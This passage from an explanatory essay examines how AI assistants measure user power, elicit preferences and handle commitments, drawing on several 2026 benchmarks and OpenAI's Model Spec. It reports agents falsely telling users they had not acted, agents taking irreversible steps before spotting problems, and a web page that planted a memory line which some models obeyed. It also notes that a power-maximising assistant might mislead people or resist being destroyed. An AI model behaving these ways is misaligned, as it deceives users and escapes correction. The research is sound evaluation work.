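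The assistant needs a model of how people act when they have a given goal, but it doesn't need a belief about which goal this user has. Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms, including that the names of the goals don't matter and that adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. Another axiom, a preference for reliability, requires ζ to be above 1, and they suggest ζ = 2. With that value, a person who can be sure of reaching either of two goals has 1 bit of power, while a person with a 50% chance of reaching any of four has log<sub>2</sub>(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

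Further parameters set how much the assistant cares about the future (γ<sub>r</sub>) and how strongly it avoids unequal power between people (ξ), unequal power over time (η) and uncertainty (ρ). β<sub>r</sub> sets how single-mindedly it maximises the resulting measure of power. Heitzig and Potham want this limited because the measure will probably miss some aspects of power. Their paper analyses simple theoretical cases and leaves testing for later.

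### How long the menu should be

Someone who never made mistakes would gain power from every extra goal they could reach. Heitzig and Potham show that for a person who chooses imperfectly, the best menu is finite. Suppose there are *k* options, each leading to a different goal, and the person picks the one they want with probability

*C* = *e*<sup>β</sup> / (*e*<sup>β</sup> + *k* − 1)

At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β rises they make fewer mistakes. Their power is

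*I*(*k*) = log<sub>2</sub> *k* + ζ log<sub>2</sub> [*e*<sup>β</sup> / (*e*<sup>β</sup> + *k* − 1)]

The first term grows with the length of the menu and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/*k* = ζ/(*e*<sup>β</sup> + *k* − 1), so the best length is

*k*\* = (*e*<sup>β</sup> − 1) / (ζ − 1)

This confirms the published formula, which had already appeared in an earlier version of the proposal, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). (The 2026 proof misplaces the exponent ζ in its expression for *C*, but the result is correct.) With β = 2 and ζ = 2, *k*\* is 6.4:

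| Options | Chance of picking the one they want | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.094 |
| 7 | 55% | 1.092 |
| 10 | 45% | 1.02 |
| 40 | 16% | 0.02 |

The user has the most power with six options, and barely more with forty than with one. This effect depends only on people making more mistakes with longer lists. Unlike choice overload, it does not require long lists to be unpleasant.

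The best length changes with the parameters, so six should not be taken as advice. At β = 3 the best length is 19, and at β = 2 and ζ = 3 it is about 3. If ζ were 1, longer would always be better. The model also treats every wrong pick as a complete failure, even though picking flat 3B instead of 3A would hardly matter.

The result is least helpful for a user who doesn't know their own taste. With ζ = 2, two options give the user more power than one only if they would pick the right one more than 71% of the time. Below that, the assistant should offer a single option, which it would have to choose without knowing what the user wants. In the model, though, mistakes are slips by someone who has a goal. Heitzig and Potham allow β to depend on the situation, so an assistant can also increase the user's power by making the options easier to compare, which justifies a longer menu.

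### The measures compared

The table applies each measure to three menus. For Heitzig and Potham's measure, the user has β = 2 and ζ is 2.

| | One central flat | One central flat, one suburban | Ten near-identical central flats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Empowerment, if each flat is a distinct outcome | 0 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Empowerment, if only the area matters | 0 | 1 | 0 |
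| Heitzig and Potham's power, if each flat is a goal | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Heitzig and Potham's power, if each area is a goal | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Kreps's value | 7.6 | 10 | 7.6 |

Counting options ranks the ten flats first, and so do the two newer measures unless the designer tells the assistant that only the area matters. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the choice of goals can distort their measure, for example when some goals come in many more variations than others. Kreps's value doesn't need the instruction about area, because near-identical flats have nearly the same utility under every taste and so add almost nothing. An assistant without any estimate of this user's tastes still needs information about which differences people tend to care about.

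### Whether such an assistant would ever commit

A binding lease in the centre reduces the user's choice of areas from 1 bit to 0, so an assistant that maximised only this number would never sign one. In the online discussion *questions about value lock in paternalism and empowerment*, a supporter of empowerment concedes that people sometimes want to "spend" their options.

One reply is that the user, rather than the assistant, can commit to an option. Du and colleagues' robot opens the doors, and the person walks through. Heitzig and Potham argue that their assistant would eventually obey an order, since otherwise the user could not attain the goal behind it, though it may ask for confirmation first. In their example, the user gives a wrong answer 10% of the time and discounts each step of delay by 1%. Obeying at once gives a *C* of 0.89, one confirmation raises it to 0.96, and a second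 lowers it slightly, so the assistant asks once.

That calculation assumes the assistant puts no weight on the user's later power. The 2025 version of the proposal notes that an assistant that did value this power would ask more often, because every delay keeps the choice open longer. The listing might expire before it stopped asking. A user who says "just find me somewhere" is a harder case, because their request doesn't favour one area over another.

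Some commitments increase the user's power. A year's lease may let the user enrol a child in a local school, which a monthly room might not. Heitzig and Potham also prove that, with a perfectly rational user, the assistant never loses by committing to what it would have done anyway, such as holding a flat until Friday. This is because the user can then plan around the commitment.

### Unwanted options and their costs

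Suppose the second option is a derelict warehouse instead of a home in the suburb. Kreps's value stays at 7.6 if nobody would choose the warehouse, whatever their tastes, but the menu still has two options and 1 bit of empowerment. Heitzig and Potham's measure also counts the warehouse, because they require the set of possible goals to cover every state of the world. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* argues that freedom of choice has no value in itself. If so, keeping the warehouse available does not benefit the user.

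The natural remedy is to give likely goals more weight. Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle ground with assistance games, in which the assistant starts out ignorant, learns about the user and replaces the plain sum with an average weighted by the probability *p*(*g*) of each goal. In the housing example, this leads back to Kreps. When the user can either reach an area for certain or not at all, Kreps's value is

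4 + 6 × Σ<sub>*g*</sub> *p*(*g*) *C<sub>g</sub>*

which is 7.6 with only the centre available and 10 with both areas. The warehouse gets a probability of zero and drops out.

Weights on goals leave out the cost of keeping an option open. Du and colleagues' objective can include that cost in its first term, but then the designer has to choose *c*, the value of a bit. If waiting preserves 1 bit that a binding lease would remove, the assistant will wait whenever the cost *k* is below *c*. The correct limit was 2.4*q*, where *q* is the chance that the user's taste becomes clear in time. For a user who will learn nothing, *q* is 0, so any positive *c* is too high. Setting *c* correctly therefore requires the estimates that this approach was meant to avoid.

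Keeping a user's options open can also leave other people worse off, as when an assistant reserves five flats for a user who needs one. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examined 106 simulated layouts in which an assistant that maximised its user's empowerment reduced a bystander's. Maximising the sum of both people's empowerment increased the bystander's in 52% of the layouts, but the user earned less reward overall.

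### Tastes that the measure leaves out

A clear advantage of ignoring tastes is that the assistant has less incentive to steer the user. If it measures power without weighting goals by their probability, it gains nothing by sending only sunny photographs of the centre, since the user can reach the same areas as before. Weighting the goals restores this incentive. Even the unweighted version could have other reasons to manipulate people. Heitzig and Potham warn that it might mislead people about one another's behaviour if that helped them reach their goals, and that it would probably prevent anyone from destroying it, because the user would permanently lose its help.

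However, such an assistant has little reason to help users find out what they like. Someone in an airport hotel who can still rent in either area has the full 1 bit, and a month in the suburb would not add to it. The measure records whether the user could reach each goal if they pursued it, but not whether they know which one to pursue.

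## How language-model assistants elicit preferences and commit users

The user in the airport hotel can still rent in either area but needs help working out which they want. In 2026 several research groups tested whether language models give that kind of help, mostly with another language model playing the user. The assistants were good at searching but seldom brought up anything the user had not already thought of.

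### Questions, examples and explanations

Saracay and colleagues model a shopper with CoPref, short for co-constructed preferences. At turn *t* of a conversation, the shopper has an opinion about a set of features *S<sub>t</sub>*, which starts small. A feature joins the set when the assistant gives the kind of help it requires, which may be a question, an example or an explanation. A question is enough for some features, such as the rent, though an example or explanation also works. A question alone is not enough for other features.

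An assistant can't sort features this way just once for everybody. In the sweater study described earlier, participants asked for help with different features, and gender was the only one they all treated alike. About 44% asked for both kinds of help at some point, and the rest asked for only one. A longtime renter may have a firm view on service charges, while a first-time tenant may never have heard of them.

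CoShop, a benchmark built from records of what real people bought, watched and read, tests assistants with 300 simulated shoppers. Each shopper has a target item, which the real person bought or rated highly. The assistant can talk to the shopper for up to five turns, then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, judging only by the features they have an opinion about by then. The pair succeed if that item is the target.

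Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time, averaged over the three catalogues, when it had all the shopper's preferences from the start. When it had to draw them out in conversation, the model and the shopper succeeded 27.6% of the time.

| Model | Fashion | Films | Books | Share of preferences the shopper had formed by the end (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% | 44% |
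| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% | 23% |

The highest success rate was GPT-5.2's 56% on fashion, but GPT-4.1 mini, one of the smaller models, had the best average. It typically used all five turns. GPT-5.2 looked up nearly five times as many items but ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, and a fifth of its questions asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said. If asking a question had been enough for every feature, GPT-5.2's average success rate would have been 57.0% instead of 27.7%. None of the models offered an explanation unprompted.

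GPT-4.1 mini's average success rose from 36% to 46% when the researchers replaced its item descriptions with full lists of features. Giving it the shopper's past purchases did not help. Shoppers who were given complete descriptions and all their preferences picked the target more often than the assistants had ranked it first. This is a reason to leave the final choice to users once they have learned what matters to them.

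The low scores partly reflect how the researchers decided what each simulated shopper could say. They used purchase records and counted a feature as easy to state if the person had chosen it unusually often. As a result, every simulated book shopper needed an explanation before having a preference about a book's author, and every fashion shopper had to see an example before wanting something waterproof. Real people can usually answer questions about such features without that help. In addition, the program that interpreted the assistants' messages correctly identified the features in a question only 74% of the time. CoShop is therefore more useful for comparing assistants than for predicting how often they would fail a real shopper.

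### Preferences that appear during the search

*ACCORD* (2026) distinguishes four ways a user's first instructions to an assistant can fall short of what the user wants, and tests them in online shopping and travel booking. The table gives a housing example of each, with the scores of the best-scoring model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. A score of 1 means the model satisfied every preference of that kind.

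| Kind of preference | Housing example | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated and firm | The user needs a lift but has not said so | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Unstated and flexible | They would like a balcony but could do without | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unachievable | They want two bedrooms at a rent that covers only one, and would settle for one | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered | They realise they want a shared garden when the assistant mentions one | 0.23 | 0.65 |

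Flexible preferences score highly in part because an option that fails to meet one still earns some credit. The score of 0.23 for triggered preferences is based on only about 35 of them, because the shopping tasks contain few. But the other four models (Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1) also did worst on triggered preferences in the shopping tasks.

Sonnet 4.5 satisfied every preference in at most 29.1% of the shopping tasks and 21% of the travel tasks. The standard is strict because a shopping task has about five preferences and a travel task about eleven. An assistant with an independent 80% chance of satisfying each preference would satisfy all five only 33% of the time and all eleven only 9%.

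In a typical shopping task, Sonnet 4.5 took about 23 actions in the shop and sent the user two messages. The researchers then instructed the models to decide before every step whether to raise an uncertainty with the user. This made little difference to the stronger models, but Llama sent the user so many questions that it ran out of turns, and the share of travel tasks it completed fell from 95.7% to 22.5%.

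Telling an assistant to look for uncertainty is unlikely to help with triggered preferences, because nothing in the request looks uncertain. A user who doesn't want a shared garden and a user who has never thought about one will both leave it out of the request. The assistant has to mention gardens without any particular reason to. In the benchmark, a general question such as "Is there anything else you'd like?" elicits no preference, and the user states one only when the assistant mentions the specific feature.

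However, some of the triggered preferences are odd. One simulated shopper wants a 19-serving pack of protein powder but will say so only if the assistant mentions that size. An assistant could score well on such tasks by reciting every detail of every product, which would exhaust a real person.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PrefIx*, tested how adapting to a user's preferred way of working affects an assistant's marks. Their simulated users differed in how they liked to work with an assistant, including how often they wanted to confirm a step, and showed this only through their behaviour. When they did not adapt to the user, four models earned their lowest marks for efficiency, between 2.4 and 3.0 out of 5. Adapting raised their overall marks by 3.6% to 11.6%. The judges were also language models, though their marks correlated moderately to strongly with people's. A housing assistant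 could adapt in a similar way, raising several unfamiliar features at once for a patient user and only the most important one for a user who gives very short replies.

Developers have since replaced the models that produced these results. The newest Claude and GPT models behaved very differently from earlier ones in the test of ambiguous requests described below, so these scores do not measure what today's best assistants can do.

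### What simulated users can show

With a simulated user, researchers can repeat the same conversation with many assistants, see whether each one raised a feature, showed a useful example or bought something before asking, and check the outcome against a known answer. That check would be hard with real shoppers, since nobody knows what they would have chosen if they had understood all the options.

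CoShop and ACCORD fix every preference before the conversation starts. This gives them a known answer, but it is also their main limitation, because they can test only preference discovery and not construction. Neither can detect whether an assistant steers people's preferences. If an assistant showed only sunny photographs of the city centre, a real user with no settled taste might come to prefer it, but a simulated user assigned a preference for the suburb would keep that preference.

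Simulated shoppers are also easier to teach than people. In CoPref, one well-chosen message is enough to form a preference, and the shopper never forgets it or changes their mind. If an assistant fails to mention an important feature even to these shoppers, it will probably fail to mention it to a person. Success is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show that a person would have followed the explanation or would still be happy with their choice months later.

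Training on simulated users can carry over to real ones. Saracay and colleagues note that Kim and colleagues, whose model of hidden wishes appeared earlier, trained assistants on simulated users and found that real users were then more satisfied. *ACCORD* warns that gains on its own benchmark may not carry over to real users, because they are less predictable than simulated ones and the scores leave out frustration and trust.

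### Which actions an assistant can undo

Once an assistant starts to act, how hard it is to accommodate a user's change of mind depends on what the assistant has already done. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) sort the actions of such programs, which they call agents, into four classes.

| Class | Housing example | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent (changes nothing) | Reading listings | Nothing |
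| Reversible (has an exact opposite) | Adding a flat to a shortlist | Removing it |
| Compensable (a further step can make up for it) | Signing a lease with an exit clause | Paying the fee |
| Irreversible | Paying a non-refundable deposit | Impossible or too expensive |

("Idempotent" usually means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once, which is also true of some actions that do change things.)

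The classes measure exit costs only roughly. Leases with exit fees of 1 and 5 are both classed as compensable, but an assistant should treat them differently. The classes also omit doing nothing, although letting the last suburban listing lapse can be as final as signing a lease in the centre.

Suppose a user revises a request so that it conflicts with something the assistant has already done. Zhai and colleagues point out that if the action was compensable, even clever planning can't spare the assistant from having to make up for it. If the action was irreversible, the assistant can't fully satisfy the new request. A more capable model would face the same limits, but if the action is signing a lease, the landlord could change them by offering an exit clause, or the assistant could by putting off signing.

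The paper proposes measuring a task by its reversibility ratio, the share of the available tools that fall into the first two classes. It claims that an agent with a ratio of ρ will take at least (1 − ρ)*n* costly actions in *n* steps on average. This holds only if costly tools make up at least as large a share of the agent's actions as they do of its toolkit. Suppose a housing assistant has four tools, one of which signs leases. If it searches and updates the shortlist 20 times and then signs once, the formula predicts at least five costly actions, but the assistant has taken only one.

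Zhai and colleagues also give a rule for handling a revised request. The agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, undoes what it can from that point on, and continues from there. In simulated tasks with DeepSeek-V3, this worked about as well as starting over and discarded about one fifteenth as many completed steps.

The rule requires the assistant to undo later actions even when they are unrelated to the conflict. If the assistant signs a lease in the centre and then books a flight, and the user switches to the suburb, the assistant must cancel both, although the user still needs the flight. Booking the flight first would avoid this. When the actions can be done in any order, an assistant that follows the rule should finish with the one the user is most likely to reconsider.

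### Knowing when not to act

An assistant that understood how hard commitments can be to undo would be more careful before changing anything. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, found little sign of this. They built 263 pairs of agent tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent has everything it needs and should go ahead. The other task differs in one respect, such as a missing detail, a contradiction or a broken tool, and the agent should decline or ask. An agent scores only if it gets both right, so one that always acts or always refuses gets 0%, and one that acts at random gets at most 25% on average.

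Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of 17 models, at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out, but declined only 59.1% of those they should have declined. They declined no more reliably when the task would have changed something (58.5%) than when it only called for information (61.8%).

Some agents acted first and found the problem afterwards. Seven of the models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A housing assistant would make the same mistake if it gave notice on the user's old flat before checking that the new one was still available. Among failures where the warning sign appeared partway through the task, 74% came after a tool had already returned it to the agent.

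In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it acted and then told the user that it had not. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did this in roughly one in ten runs on tasks where acting would change something. A user who believes such a message has no reason to use an exit clause, even if using it is easy.

In this benchmark, every task that an agent should decline has a flaw the agent could find in the request, the tools or the records. A user's confident request for a year's lease in a city they have never visited has no such flaw, so an agent could get every pair right and still sign that lease without suggesting a trial.

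### When two records fit the request

Suppose a user writes "Take the flat on Mill Street", but two flats are to let there. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, propose that an agent may act if it has seen that only one record fits, if the user has clarified which one they mean, or if it tells the user about the ambiguity while they can still undo the action. The last condition lets an assistant act first and ask afterwards when the action is easy to undo.

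The researchers asked agents to do things such as cancel a named passenger's flight reservation, and varied what a search returned. In the main tests, the agents could not undo the action. The table shows how often they went ahead.

| Reservations that match | What the search returns | 36 earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | That reservation | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
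| Two | The first only | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| Two | The first, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
| Two | The first, with a count of two | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two | Both | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When researchers asked them separately, most of the earlier agents could report that there were two reservations, but many still cancelled the one they could see. When the search gave a count, the newest models always opened the second reservation and then never acted. This is a large improvement in a short time, but the models still depend on the search tool to show that another record exists. In a simulated shop where two customers shared a name and postcode and the tool returned the wrong one first, two of the newest models changed the wrong customer's account in about a fifth of conversations.

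Users can also help an assistant catch a mistake by stating the assumption behind a request. When a user asked earlier agents to delete a folder or make a similar change, and the record showed that the folder was not empty, the agents went ahead 67% of the time. If the user had added that the folder was empty, they went ahead only 28% of the time, because they had a claim to check. Likewise, a tenant who writes "End my old lease, the new one is signed" gives the assistant a chance to notice if the new lease isn't signed.

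Zhao and colleagues then told 13 of the earlier agents that they could undo the action, and gave them a tool to do it. Agents that had held back became more willing to act, which is reasonable. But 12 agents acted when the search counted two matches, and 11 of them mentioned the other match in at most half of those cases.

Being able to undo a choice helps users little if they don't know the assistant made one. Suppose an assistant picks at random between two flats on Mill Street, one worth 10 to the user and the other worth 4. The user can switch without losing anything, but won't notice the other flat unless the assistant mentions it. If the assistant always mentions it, the result is worth 10. If it does so half the time, the result is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 = 8.5 on average, and if it never does, 7. Asking first would be better than mentioning the other flat half the time, unless the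 annoyance of being asked took away more than 1.5. The researchers did not run this test on the newest models, so we don't know whether those models would report their assumptions.

### Stored preferences as commitments

An assistant with memory can commit a user to a preference without a formal agreement. If it saves "prefers short answers" after one conversation, it will apply that note to later questions the user did not have in mind at the time. The user can easily delete the note, but they have to know that it exists and is affecting the answers.

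*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested how such notes affect five models' answers to 100 everyday questions. Twenty of these were about choices that depend on the user's values, such as whether to take the train or fly with young children. In some conditions, the model's memory said that the user preferred short, simple answers. In others, the user had earlier asked the model to summarise a web page containing a line that told AI assistants to remember that the reader wanted very short answers without warnings. The table shows how often each model then picked an option for the user without setting out the trade-off.

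| Model | Nothing stored about style | User's preference for short answers | Line planted by a web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0–3% | 33% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0–3% | 38% | 80% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0–3% | 10% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0–3% | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0–3% | 3% | 0% |

DeepSeek and Gemini saved the planted line as the user's own preference every time, and Claude Haiku never did. The model thus chose the train for a user who had asked only for fewer words or had asked for nothing.

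The models also recorded passing remarks as lasting traits. After a chat about something like organising a garage, in which the user mentioned being anxious and hopeless with numbers, GPT-6 Luna noted that the user gets anxious easily and that it should avoid making tasks feel overwhelming. With such a note, four of the five models left important information out of unrelated answers more often than they did without one. For most of them, part of the difference came from simply having had an earlier chat.

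Cahyono compared two remedies. Telling the models to keep essential information and admit any omissions made them more open about what they had left out, but much of the essential information was still missing. The second remedy worked better. The model first listed what the user needed to know, without seeing the stored profile, and then wrote a short answer that included those points. With a profile that described the user as anxious and fond of brevity, and a request to keep things simple, this method reduced the share of choices that DeepSeek made for the user from 60% to 15%, and Claude Haiku's from 40% to 0%.

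These percentages come from only 20 or 40 answers per model, which other language models judged. Language models also wrote and checked the questions, and Cahyono, who is not an expert in the subjects, reviewed them. When a language model played the user and planned what to do next, the planted line did not lead to worse plans, perhaps because the model filled the gaps from its own knowledge, which a tenant might not be able to do.

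Notes about a user's tastes could do similar harm if the user is still learning what they like, although the study did not test such notes. Suppose the assistant shows the user three central flats, the user likes one, and the assistant saves "prefers the centre". It then searches only there, so the user never sees anything that might change their mind. The assistant that kept ordering from the regular café locked its user in the same way.

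Cahyono recommends that assistants record where each belief about a user came from, let the user see it, and never save preferences from a web page or document. If the user's preferences are still unsettled, the assistant should also record what they have experienced. For example, it should write "liked a central flat, has not seen the suburb" rather than "prefers the centre", so that it is reminded to show them the suburb.

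### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how the company wants its models to behave. The overview of the 2025 version began with the company's own goals, such as empowering users and preventing serious harm. In March 2026, OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explained that models should follow a chain of command, made up of the Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, rather than pursue these goals independently. The company gave its respect for human autonomy as a reason.

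On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it did so because models are taking more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

Several of these values apply when a user is still discovering their preferences. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". An assistant that explains service charges before asking about them does this better than one that picks a flat from the user's first message. Honesty covers what the model does and what it is uncertain about, so an assistant that takes one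 of two matching flats should mention the other. Minimising harm includes taking account of an action's foreseeable consequences, such as the cost of leaving a lease.

A new part of the Spec explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context as evidence of what people intend and prefer. This is sensible for a user with settled tastes who doesn't want to repeat them. But if a user has seen only central flats, those memories are weak evidence, and an assistant that relied on them would be following an intention the user had barely formed. The assistant then has a reason to book a central flat because it should be faithful to the user's intent, but also a reason to arrange a few viewings in the suburb first because it should support the user's agency.

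The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that OpenAI's Model Spec helps enough with choices this hard. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. He objected that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples, so those examples teach a model little about hard cases.
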